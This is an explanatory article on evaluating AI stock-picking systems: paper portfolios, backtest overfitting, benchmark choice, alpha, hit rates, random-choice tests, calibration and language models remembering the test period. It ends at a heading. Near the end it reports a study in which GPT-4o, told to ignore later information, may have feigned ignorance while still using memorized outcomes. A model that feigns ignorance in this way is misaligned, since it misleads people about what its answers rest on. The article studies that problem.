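# Paper-trading and out-of-sample track records for judging AI investment recommendations

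## What is a paper portfolio, and how does it differ from a backtest?

Paper trading means tracking investment decisions at real market prices without investing any money. Beginners use it to learn, and professionals use it to test a strategy before putting money into it. More recently, researchers have used it to judge artificial intelligence. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, can recommend shares based on company news. A trading agent is a program that gathers prices and headlines, prompts a model for buy and sell decisions, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator.

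Many studies of AI systems that recommend investments report good returns on past data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 18 of these studies in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* and concluded that they generally reported too little to support a claim of investable profit. How reliable a record is depends heavily on how the tester made it, and above all on whether the picks came before or after the outcomes.

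### From a tip to a score

Nobody can judge a single recommendation such as "buy company X" right or wrong as it stands, because the shares might rise for a week and then fall for a year, or rise by less than the rest of the market.

Suppose an AI system recommends buying stock X on a Monday evening, after the exchange has closed. The tester first records the date and time, which determine what the system could have known. The entry price must be one that a follower could have got, so the tester uses Tuesday's opening price, say $50, rather than Monday's close. The tester also sets a holding period (20 trading days, about a month), a size (5% of the portfolio) and a benchmark portfolio, which is a passive holding to compare the pick against, such as an index fund that tracks the whole market. If X trades at $53 after 20 trading days, the pick has returned 6%. If the index fund returned 4%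 over the same period, the pick beat it by 2 percentage points. At 5% of the portfolio, the pick adds 0.1 percentage points to the portfolio's return relative to the benchmark.

Using the wrong entry price can create a false profit. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that bought a stock for one day after a headline about good results and bet against it after a bad one. When Wang matched headlines to closing prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the close, too late for anyone to trade at that price. When Wang moved each trade to the first market opening after publication, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

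A *recommendation log* is a dated, complete list of picks, each entered before anyone knows its outcome. Completeness matters as much as dating, because leaving out the losers makes any system look good. A *paper portfolio* is a simulated portfolio that follows the recommendations at real market prices without investing money. A *forward record* is the results that build up after the tester has fixed the system and the rules of the test, whether the portfolio is on paper or holds real money.

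### The basic measures

*Return* is the percentage change in a portfolio's value over a period, including dividends. *Volatility* is the spread of those returns around their average, usually given as a standard deviation per year. *Beta* is how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 tends to gain 1.5% when the market gains 1% and lose 1.5% when it falls 1%. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market, or to a style such as growth stocks, would have earned (the next section shows how to estimate it). The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the risk-free rate, such as the yield on Treasury bills, divided by the volatility of that excess return.

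These measures can give very different results for the same method. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 32 AI trading methods on 2025 cryptocurrency prices. One method, built on DeepSeek, had the highest alpha, 278%, but lost 43% of its money. It traded with borrowed money, and its volatility was 261%.

### Cowles and the forecasters

In 1927 the American economist Alfred Cowles began collecting the stock recommendations of the financial press and the share purchases of financial institutions. Over four and a half years he tabulated more than 7,500 recommendations and transactions, with prices and dividends he gathered by hand (Edwards, 2013, *Eighty-one years later*). *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) reports the results for 45 professional agencies, some of which picked stocks while others forecast the direction of the market.

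According to the summary quoted in Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, the stock picks of 16 financial services did 1.43% a year worse than the average common stock, and those of 20 fire insurance companies did 1.20% worse. Cowles also studied 24 publications that tried to predict the market. To see how a forecaster with no skill would have done, he used playing cards to produce 24 records of random buying and selling. The publications did 4% a year worse than the average random record. The best publications gained no more than the best random records, according to a passage quoted by The Irrelevant Investor, and the worst tended to lose more than the worst random records.

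Cowles also had to deal with advice too vague to score directly. In a follow-up study, *Stock Market Forecasting* (1944), Cowles had two readers independently grade how bullish each forecast was, and turned the average grade into a position. A fully bullish forecast put all of the imaginary investor's money into stocks, a doubtful one put in half, and a fully bearish one put in none. On that scale, 11 forecasters, followed for between 10 and 15½ years, beat the random record by an average of 0.2% a year. Anyone who scores a chatbot's "cautiously optimistic" has to make the same kind of conversion, and should fix the rule before seeing the prices.

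Later work has cast doubt on one of Cowles's verdicts. His 1933 study included William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose calls over 26 years were right 45 times and wrong 45 times. Following them would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% for the Dow Jones stocks. But Cowles did not adjust these returns for risk, as Dimanid and Veloce note in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*. An investor who sold whenever Hamilton turned pessimistic would have avoided some of the market's swings, so the lower return may have been good for the risk taken. In *The Dow Theory*, Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998) re-examined the same editorials and found positive alpha and high Sharpe ratios.

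### The three dates

Cowles needed years to get an answer. A *backtest*, which simulates how a strategy would have done on past data, can give one in an afternoon, and the tester can then change the rule and run it again. Such easy repetition is very useful, but it is also the main problem with backtesting, because someone who tries enough variations on the same ten years will find one that fits chance patterns in those years. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a primary reason why strategies that look good in a backtest disappoint in practice. An outsider usually can't tell how overfitted a strategy is, because analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, according to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014).

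Data are *in-sample* for a system if they influenced its design, tuning or training, and *out-of-sample* otherwise. For an AI that recommends investments, this classification depends on three dates.

**When did someone last tune the strategy?** Tuning includes rewriting the prompt, swapping the model or changing the largest allowed position. As a precaution, testers usually set aside a stretch of past data, called a historical *holdout*, until the tuning is over. Yu and colleagues trained on prices from 2021 to 2023, chose settings using 2024 prices and kept 2025 as the holdout. They then froze the settings, ran the better methods in a paper account from June 4 to September 21, 2026, and traded four of them with real money for the last four weeks.

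A holdout period becomes less reliable as a test each time it is used to choose between methods. Yu and colleagues used 2025 results to decide which methods to paper-trade, so for those methods 2025 was no longer fully out-of-sample. Eight of them were conventional machine-learning methods, with a median return of 36.0% in the 2025 backtest and -9.8% in paper trading. Some of that drop is probably due to selecting the methods that did best in 2025. Some may be due to the market, since Bitcoin fell about 8% in 2025 and rose 30% during the paper test. These figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

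*Walk-forward testing*, which the trader Robert Pardo introduced in 1992, extends the holdout over many years. The tester tunes the strategy on, say, 2015 to 2017 and records how those settings do in 2018. The window then moves forward a year, so the tester tunes on 2016 to 2018 and tests on 2019, and so on. The test years together form a long record in which every setting was chosen before the results it produced. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) describes the method as the industry standard for realistic trading simulation. However, a tester who repeats the whole exercise with different window lengths until the combined record looks good has tuned on the test years.

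A model's **training cutoff** is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Walk-forward testing moves the tuning date forward but doesn't change the training cutoff. A language model trained on text up to 2026 has the 2020 crash in its training data, so its output may draw on what happened even if the tester keeps later prices out of the prompt.

A model's training cutoff can leave very little past data to test on. Wang ran six models on the US market from January 2 to November 11, 2026. By the vendors' dates, the whole period fell after the cutoff of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (July 2025), but only the last four or five months fell after that of the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026). None of the six had a clean test on 2020 or 2022. Xu and colleagues also point out that nobody has independently verified vendors' claims about training cutoffs. Cao, Peng and colleagues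 (2026), citing earlier work, note in *FinCosmos* that the effective cutoff can be months before the stated one. An error in that direction doesn't invalidate a test that starts after the stated date, but the test leaves out some usable months.

If a pick was logged before its outcome existed, the outcome can't have influenced it through the training data, a web page revised later, or carelessly matched dates. The logging date therefore protects against this kind of leakage better than any amount of care with historical data. The tuning date still matters, though. If the builder rewrites the prompt in July after looking at the results so far, the picks from before July are in-sample for the new version, even though they were all honestly logged.

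Researchers often fail to report even basic details of their tests. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents and found that only 50 reported a chronological split between tuning and test data.

### Five kinds of evidence

The three dates give a rough ranking, from the weakest protection against hindsight to the strongest.

| Evidence | How the dates fall | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
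|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample backtest | Tuning used the test period | Ideas that fail even with hindsight | Overfitting, model memory, luck, unrealistic prices |
| Historical holdout or walk-forward test | Tuning used only earlier data; the training cutoff may be later than the test | Settings fitted to the test period, if nobody reused it | Model memory, repeated attempts, luck, unrealistic prices |
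| Replay after the training cutoff | Tuning and cutoff both come before the test period; the picks come after it | Model memory, if the cutoff is right | Later information in the inputs, repeated attempts, a short period, unrealistic prices |
| Live paper record | Tuning, cutoff and log entry all come before the outcome | Any knowledge of the outcome | Luck, market exposure, missing picks, whether real orders would fill at those prices |
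| Live money record | As on paper, with real orders | Imaginary trades, at the size traded | Luck, market exposure, missing accounts, larger sums |

A *replay* is a backtest that feeds an AI agent past prices and news step by step, as if live. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, a paper from October 2026, reports on STEWARD, a system that traded a live $100,000 paper account at a broker from April 8 to September 10, 2026. Unlike an agent in a replay, STEWARD could not have benefited from memory of the period, because it recorded every decision before the outcome existed. The broker simulated the trades against live quotes, so the prices, timing and rejected orders were real, but the simulation left out market impact, the way a large order pushes the price against the buyer.

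The ranking orders the records by how well they keep out future information, not by how much each one proves, and the better protected records tend to be short. The real-money stage run by Yu and colleagues lasted four weeks, which is very little time to judge skill. A live test also happens only once, as Wang points out, so nobody can rerun it for a model that comes out next year, whereas a tester can repeat a backtest across a boom, a slump and a crash. A sensible tester will want both, and will trust the backtest mainly for rejecting bad ideas.

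### Why markets are a hard test

Good information isn't enough to beat a market, because other people have it too. Cowles concluded that it was "doubtful" whether stock market forecasters could forecast, and *Are Stock Prices Predictable?* traces the modern explanation to the efficient market hypothesis of the 1960s. Roughly, the hypothesis is that traders act on public news so quickly that the price already reflects it by the time a reader has decided what to do. An AI can therefore be right that a company is doing well and still earn nothing extra by buying its shares.

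In Wang's tests on 2026 data, any effect a headline still had on the price an hour after publication was not measurably above zero. All five models that traded more than a few times still favored the stocks with the most positive headlines. The correlation between a stock's news score and its return relative to the index over the next five days was 0.004, effectively zero.

The other difficulty is noise. Share prices move for many reasons unrelated to the reason for buying, so good picks often lose money and bad ones often make money. The AI's output is also partly random. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in the *seed* (the random setting of one run) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Across 26 runs on the benchmark's leaderboard, the 95% interval around the Sharpe ratio was typically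 3.9 units wide. With an interval that wide, a measured ratio of 1 could come from a system whose true ratio is anywhere from about -1 to 3.

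## How do you measure what the picks added?

Suppose a portfolio of AI picks returned 20% in a year when the stock market returned 14%. The picks beat the market by 6 percentage points, but the AI may not have chosen well. Its stocks may rise and fall more than the market, or belong to a group that had a good year. To measure what the picks added, the tester has to estimate what a similar portfolio chosen without skill would have earned, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as similar.

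### Choosing the benchmark portfolio

The benchmark portfolio should hold the kind of stocks the AI could have picked, include dividends, and be something an investor could have bought instead. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 (an index of about 500 large US companies) is a reasonable start for an AI that chooses among those companies. It is a poor choice for an AI that picks small biotech companies, because small companies as a group can beat or trail large ones by many percentage points in a year, and the tester would credit or blame the AI for the difference.

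A paper portfolio can also beat the S&P 500 because of how it weights its picks. The index gives the most weight to the most valuable companies, while many paper portfolios put the same amount into every pick. In *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing*, Bachelard, Chalkis and colleagues (2024) built a portfolio of S&P 500 companies based on how often the letter Z appears in each company's name. In a backtest from 2000 to 2022, it beat the index by 6.2% a year. Portfolios based on each of the other 25 letters also beat the index, as did portfolios that left out all the companies with a given letter. Almost any portfolio that doesn't weight by market value holds more of the smaller and cheaper companies than the index does, and these did well over the period. Compared with random portfolios centered on equal weights, most of the letter portfolios looked ordinary,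 although Z was still an outlier.

A test on past years can also mislead if the AI chooses from a list of today's large companies, because that list leaves out companies that were large at the time but later collapsed. Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect for January 2001 to December 2006. Money spread equally over the companies in the S&P 500 at the start of the period earned 2.3% a year, compared with 6.4% for the companies in the index at the end. Ten strategies that traded at random from the later list averaged 9.1%.

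Wang's list of 56 large US companies has this problem. Held in equal amounts, the stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, while an S&P 500 fund returned 17.2%. An AI that made 30% by picking from that list would have beaten the fund but done worse than the list as a whole. A tester who can't get the historical list should at least use an equal-weighted portfolio of the same stocks as the benchmark, so that the flaw affects both the benchmark and the AI's picks. A forward record avoids the problem if the tester sets the list at the start and doesn't change it.

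### The factor regression

A good benchmark still doesn't adjust for how much risk the AI took within its list. For that, testers use a regression, which splits the portfolio's return into parts:

*portfolio return − T-bill return = alpha + beta × (market return − T-bill return) + style exposure × style return + error*

The left side is the return above Treasury bills (T-bills), the same excess return as in the Sharpe ratio. Beta times the market's return above T-bills is what the portfolio earned by moving with the market.

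The style term does the same for a group of stocks that tend to move together. A style's return is usually the return of one group minus that of its opposite, such as small companies minus large ones or, for momentum, recent winners minus recent losers. Tuck School of Business' *Detail for Daily Momentum Factor (Mom)* describes a widely used US series in which winners and losers are roughly the top and bottom 30% of stocks by return over the past year, excluding the latest month. A regression can have several style terms.

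The error is the part of each period's return that the other terms don't explain, and it averages zero over the whole record. Alpha is the constant term, the average return left after subtracting the parts due to the market and style exposures. The tester enters one row of returns per day or month, and the software finds the alpha, beta and style exposures that minimize the sum of squared errors. With daily data, multiplying alpha by about 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a yearly figure.

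In the example at the start, suppose T-bills paid 4% and the portfolio's beta was 1.4. The portfolio beat T-bills by 16 points, and the market beat them by 10. Market exposure alone would have earned 1.4 × 10 = 14 points above T-bills, so alpha is 2 points. An investor could have earned the other 4 points of the 6-point lead by borrowing at the T-bill rate to hold more of an index fund.

If the portfolio also leaned toward recent winners, with an exposure of 0.3 to a momentum factor that returned 6% that year, momentum accounts for 0.3 × 6% = 1.8%, and alpha falls to 0.2%. (This keeps beta at 1.4, though adding a style term usually changes the estimate of beta a little.) Whether the AI deserves credit for the 1.8% depends on whether the investor could have earned it from a low-fee momentum fund instead.

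Alpha grows with the size of the bets, so testers often divide it by its volatility to get the *information ratio*. An alpha of 2% a year with a volatility of 10% gives a ratio of 0.2. The definition varies between papers. *AlphaDiverse* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for stock-ranking formulas, uses the return above the benchmark instead of alpha, so a high beta can raise the ratio in a rising market.

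The main weakness of the regression is that alpha depends on which factors the tester includes and how they are built. When Bachelard and colleagues tested their letter portfolios with a standard six-factor model, alpha was still positive and statistically significant for every letter except Q. A second model, with 13 factors, produced similar alphas but often attributed the rest of the return differently. Across the S&P 500 companies, the correlation between the two models' estimates was only 0.36 for momentum exposure and 0.16 for value exposure (a lean toward cheap stocks).

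*Should Benchmark Indices Have Alpha?* (Cremers, Petajisto and Zitzewitz, 2012) found significant nonzero alphas for the S&P 500 and for the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, mainly because of how the standard factors weight small, cheap stocks. It is therefore sensible to run the benchmark portfolio through the same regression as the AI's picks, because an alpha of 1% is not evidence that the picks added anything if an index fund has the same alpha.

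The regression also assumes that exposures stay constant, but an AI can sell half its stocks overnight. With a full record of positions, the tester can instead calculate the exposures from each day's holdings. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten AI models trading Chinese stocks. GPT-5.5 ranked second on total return but sixth on stock selection.

### Cash in a falling market

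Suppose the market falls 20% in a year when T-bills pay 4%. A portfolio that keeps half its money in an index fund and half in T-bills loses 8%, so it beats the market by 12 points without picking any stocks. Its beta is 0.5, and the regression gives an alpha of zero. In a year when the market gains 14%, the same portfolio returns 9% and trails the market by 5 points.

Something like this happened in Wang's tests on 2022 data, when the S&P 500 fund fell 18.6%. All six models lost less than the fund on average, but on a typical day the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks.

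Moving into cash shortly before a fall is a different skill from always holding a lot of cash. To separate them, the tester can compare the AI with a portfolio that held the AI's *average* cash share throughout. In Wang's test, adding four risk rules to the prompt raised returns by 9.0 points, and Wang split that gain in a similar way. The average share in stocks accounted for 4.6 points, moving in and out of stocks for 3.7, and the choice of stocks for 1.0, with a small loss from trading at the open. A test period with one crash offers only one chance to time a crash, so even a large timing gain is weak evidence of skill.

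### Scoring each pick

A portfolio produces one return a year, but its recommendation log may hold hundreds of picks, and the tester can score each one against the benchmark over a fixed horizon, as in the earlier example of stock X. Wang used horizons of 1, 5 and 20 trading days, and credited a sale with the loss it avoided relative to the index. The tester should choose the horizon in advance, because almost any stock looks good on some exit date. The horizon should also suit the advice, since five days is too short to judge a claim about next year's profits.

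The average score can mislead if the whole list tends to beat the benchmark. In Wang's tests, the stocks the agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, but the stocks they sold beat it by 0.94%, so the 1.01% is weak evidence of skill. The average also doesn't account for position sizes, so an AI can score well on its picks and still lose money by putting the most money into the bad ones.

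The *hit rate* is the share of picks that beat the benchmark. It's easy to understand and often reported, but it leaves out how much each pick gained or lost. If seven picks out of ten beat the index by 2% and the other three trail it by 8%, the hit rate is 70%, but the average pick trails the index by 1%. If four out of ten beat the index by 15% and the other six trail it by 5%, the hit rate is only 40%, but the average pick beats the index by 3%.

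The expected score for someone with no skill is not always 50%, because a few stocks make enormous gains and pull the average well above the typical result. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) found that only 47.8% of monthly returns on US stocks from 1926 to 2016 beat T-bills, even though the market as a whole beat them easily.

Compounding makes the imbalance larger over time. In Bessembinder's simplest example, a stock gains or loses 20% in each period with equal chances. After two periods it is up 44% (one chance in four), down 4% (two in four) or down 36% (one in four). The average return is zero, but the chance of a loss is 75%. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) found a median return of -6.9% and a mean above 30,000% over the full lives of nearly 30,000 US stocks. An AI with a hit rate of 45% over long horizons may therefore be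 doing well if its winners include one of the rare stocks with enormous gains.

A forecaster with no skill can be right more than 50% of the time on short-term calls on direction. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) tested whether two small open-weight language models could predict from news headlines if Nasdaq-100 stocks would rise or fall in the next trading session. The models were right 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, depending on the setup. Always naming the more common direction would have been right 53.8% of the time.

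### The information coefficient

Some systems score every stock on a list rather than naming a few to buy. The correlation between these scores and later returns, called the *information coefficient*, measures whether stocks with higher scores did better. The version based on ranks is less sensitive to a single extreme return. It is 1 if the rankings by score and by return match exactly, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

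For example, an AI ranks five stocks from 1 to 5, and their later returns rank 3rd, 1st, 5th, 2nd and 4th. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, whose squares sum to 14. With *n* stocks and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), so here it is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The tester calculates the correlation for every date and averages the results. *AlphaDiverse* divides that average by the correlations' standard deviation across dates to measure how steady they were.

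A coefficient of 0.3 would be extraordinary in real markets. *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models* (2020) calls it well accepted that a realistic model's coefficient is close to zero. If returns are roughly bell-shaped, a coefficient of 0.05 means that the higher-ranked of two stocks does better about 52% of the time. That can still be valuable to someone who makes thousands of separate bets, but not to someone who buys the AI's top five picks.

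The coefficient compares stocks on the same date, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on it. But it still reflects style exposure, so an AI that always ranks volatile stocks highest will get a positive coefficient in most rising markets. The coefficient also leaves out trading costs. In Wang's data, a language model's rating of each day's headlines had a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have eliminated the gain.

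### The random-choice test

From 1988 to 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* ran a contest between investment experts and staff members who threw darts at a stock table. Bachelard and colleagues describe several flaws in the comparison. The experts leaned toward risky stocks and recent winners, and the newspaper left out dividends. A single set of dart throws is also a poor standard, because its results depend on luck too.

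A computer can throw the darts thousands of times and make each throw resemble the pick it replaces. Wang's version works roughly as follows:

1. For each pick in the log, note the day, the stock's sector, and whether the AI bought or sold.
2. Replace the stock with a random other stock from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction.
3. Score all the replacements exactly as the real picks, with the same entry prices and horizon, and take the average.
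4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times, which gives 1,000 averages for an AI that chose at random.
5. Find where the real average falls among them.

If the real average beats 970 of the 1,000 random ones, only 3% of the random versions did as well or better. If it is near the middle, the choice of stocks within each sector added nothing measurable. Wang's agents had an average rank of 54 out of 100, while agents with no skill would average 50.

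This test is useful because the random picks share the circumstances of the real ones. If the market rose after most of the picks, or the stock list contained only survivors, the random picks benefited too. Daniel and colleagues therefore recommend random strategies as a check even against biases the tester doesn't know about. They add that the random strategies should match the real one in borrowing, holding time and amount of trading.

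Matching also determines what the test can detect, because swapping within a sector removes any credit for choosing the right sector. When Wang swapped all the holdings in each portfolio but kept their weights, the agents' average rank was 48 with swaps within sectors and 55 with swaps across all sectors, which suggests that their choice of sectors helped slightly. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) applies the same idea to start-up investments, comparing each investor's portfolio with random ones matched by size, year and type of company. The real portfolios had slightly fewer near-total losses.

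Bachelard and colleagues argue against using random portfolios to test for statistical significance, because the tester can get almost any answer by changing how the portfolios are made. Portfolios of four stocks have a much wider range of returns than portfolios of 30, so a return that is ordinary among four-stock portfolios can look remarkable among 30-stock ones. Random portfolios also tend to center on equal weights, which gives them the same advantage over the index that the letter portfolios had.

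Keeping the AI's own dates and weights addresses much but not all of this criticism. An AI that picks the most volatile stock in each sector will outrank the random versions in a rising market, unless the tester also matches on beta. An AI's picks also often resemble one another, so they tend to win or lose together more than random picks do. That may be why Wang found 7 of 91 runs above the 95th percentile and 6 below the 5th, when chance would put between 4 and 5 at each end. A high rank in a single run is therefore weaker evidence than its percentile suggests.

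### When the AI states a probability

Some systems attach a probability to each pick, such as "70% likely to beat the index over the next month". These probabilities are *calibrated* if about 70% of the picks with that label beat the index, and likewise for other labels. To check, the tester groups the picks by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and hit rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of picks. This average is the *expected calibration error*.

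Suppose an AI gives 50 picks a 60% chance of being right and another 50 picks an 80% chance, and 30 picks in each group turn out right. The stated probability matches the results in the first group and is 20 points too high in the second, so the calibration error is 0.10. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) points out that always saying 50% scores 0.25. The AI scores 0.26, which is worse even though 60% of its picks were right, because it was overconfident on half of them. Always saying 60% would have scored 0.24.

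An AI can be well calibrated without being able to tell good picks from bad ones. If it gives every pick a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of them are, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help you choose among the picks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) therefore measures separately whether confidence is higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones.

The models that Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested were right only about half the time, although one way of measuring their confidence put it at about 97%, for a calibration error of 0.47. Rescaling the confidence scores with 2021 data cut the error to 0.03 or 0.04 in 2022 and 2023. But rescaling didn't change how the picks ranked by confidence, so the most confident tenth contained the same picks and was no more accurate. Large models can be overconfident too. The ten models that Zhu and colleagues tested,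 which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had calibration errors between 0.25 and 0.43.

Calibration matters most when confidence determines how much to invest. Singh and Rezaeimanesh also built portfolios that put more money behind more confident predictions, and used 2021 data to scale them to an annual volatility of 5%. When they used the raw confidence of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, volatility in the following two years was 2.3 to 2.8 times that target.

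Bets based on well-calibrated forecasts can still lose money, because the price already reflects other people's forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested five language models on prediction-market events. All five were better calibrated than the market prices, but even the best, GPT-5, got back less than a dollar for each dollar it bet, and most got back less than 90 cents.

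## Why can a backtest mislead about an AI's picks?

A tester can calculate every measure in the previous section from a backtest, but none of them shows whether hindsight influenced the picks. The person who builds the strategy can introduce hindsight by trying many versions on the same past data and keeping the best. A language model's training data can also introduce it, because that data usually covers the test period.

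Anyone with a chatbot can run into both problems in a few minutes. In *ChatGPT Stock Picking Backtest*, LeCompte describes asking ChatGPT for the ten best stocks for each year from 2020 to 2024 and telling it to use only information that was public before that year began. But LeCompte asked all five questions on January 12, 2025, when the model's training data probably covered most of those years. If the 2020 list included Zoom, that might reflect a good analysis of what investors knew in December 2019 or thousands of later articles about video calls during the pandemic. The return would be the same either way. If the list did badly, the user could ask for "growth stocks" instead, or try another chatbot, until a list did well.

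### Keeping the version that worked

Suppose a tester writes 32 prompts for picking stocks. None has any skill, so each has a 50% chance of beating the index in any year. If their results are independent, on average one of the 32 will beat the index five years in a row. Keeping that prompt because its record looks impressive is a simple example of backtest overfitting, since its chance of beating the index in the sixth year is still 50%.

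An AI strategy has many settings to vary. Four models, three prompts, three stock lists and three holding periods make 108 versions. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) points out that a computer can try millions of variations of an ordinary trading rule. AI agents can now do the searching too, but Xia and colleagues note that they face the same problem of telling real patterns from noise. Sury warns in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that faster testing on the same data produces more false positives.

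You can overfit even if you try only one version. If you copy a prompt from a forum because it did well last year, other people have already done the selecting.

The way a tester splits the data can also leak answers. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes AI agents that ranked futures contracts by their expected return over the next 20 days. In 26 of 28 runs, scores on randomly chosen validation days were more than 0.2 higher than on private test data. The score was a rank correlation, like the information coefficient, so an error of 0.2 is very large. The likely cause is that neighboring days have nearly the same answer, since 20-day returns starting on a Monday and the following Tuesday share 19 of their 20 days. When the validation days came later instead, the median score of 115 runs was 0.009 below the private result.

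### How much survives out of sample

The best evidence on how much of a backtested return survives comes from ordinary stock strategies. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics, such as momentum and company size, that 80 peer-reviewed studies had linked to later returns. For most of them, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best expected returns and bet against the worst fifth. They then compared three periods:

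| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| The years the original study used | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After those years, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

To allow for differences between the 97 predictors, McLean and Pontiff also ran a regression:

*monthly return = predictor's own level + a × (after sample, before publication) + b × (after publication) + error*

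Each bracket equals 1 in the months it describes and 0 otherwise. The estimates were -0.150 percentage points for *a* and -0.337 for *b*, declines of 26% and 58% from the original 0.582%.

The 26% decline is an upper limit on the effect of overfitting and similar errors, because some investors may have traded on the findings before publication. The further decline probably comes largely from investors who read the papers and made the same trades. Returns fell most for the predictors that had looked best in the original studies. All 97 predictors came from studies that had passed peer review and a test of statistical significance. Most people's experiments with chatbots have passed neither, so their returns will probably fall by more than 26%.

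*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 algorithms with at least six months of out-of-sample results from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading strategies. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between the backtest and later results was larger for strategies whose creators had run more backtests, as you would expect from overfitting. But six months is a short and noisy period, so even a sound backtest would have predicted performance poorly. Measures of risk, such as volatility and the largest fall from a peak, were more useful predictors than the Sharpe ratio.

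Professionals' backtests can mislead too. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarizes a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The median Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in the backtest.

### How a model can remember the test period

The rules in these studies used only the data that the tester gave them. A language model's answer also depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts:

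*answer = f(prompt, parameters)*

Limiting the prompt to information from 2019 doesn't change the model's parameters, which reflect everything it was trained on. The tester wants the answer the model would have given if its training had stopped in 2019, but that version usually doesn't exist. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, point out that an audit of the input data can't detect this problem, because the leaked information is inside the model.

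Knowledge of later events can leak into tasks that don't look like forecasting. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate the article as optimistic, while one whose training data includes the 2008 crash might rate it as negative. A backtest that sold housing stocks on the negative rating would show excellent results.

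Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, on how much market data it could reproduce. They gave it a date and asked for the S&P 500's closing level that day. Its average error was 0.61% over 8,488 trading days from 1990 to September 2023, and 16.9% on the days after the cutoff for which it gave an answer. Its answers got the direction of the index's movement right on 80.6% of days before the cutoff and 45.7% after it.

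Recall was more accurate for large companies than for small ones. For month-end share prices from 2014 to the cutoff, the average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. This problem therefore most affects backtests on famous companies in recent years, which are what most people would try first.

Leaving dates out of the prompt may not help much. Given a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without the date, GPT-4o named the right month and year 90% of the time. For headlines from after its training cutoff, it was right 21% of the time.

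### Telling the model to ignore what happened later

Telling a model to ignore later information, as LeCompte did, may not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. In one version, the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. In a separate test on quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though the test covered only six quarters.

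The results changed when the instruction appeared in both the system prompt and the question. GPT-4o then gave no answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and it was right on 69% of the rest. The model may have followed the instruction, or it may have imitated ignorance while the later information still affected its answers. The paper's main theoretical argument is that nobody can tell the difference from the answers alone, because a correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could come from real or feigned ignorance. Further training to make a model "forget" has the same problem unless someone can check what the training removed.

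In another test, closer to a stock-picking backtest, they asked GPT-4o for each day's S&P 500 close and told it to use no knowledge from after the day before. With that instruction, the average error rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%, and the share of days with the right direction fell from 80.6% to 69.6%. Even the lower share is implausibly high for real forecasts, so the model was probably still using later knowledge. Hiding company names or using a model trained only on old text goes further than an instruction, though those methods have their own problems.

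### How much memory adds to returns

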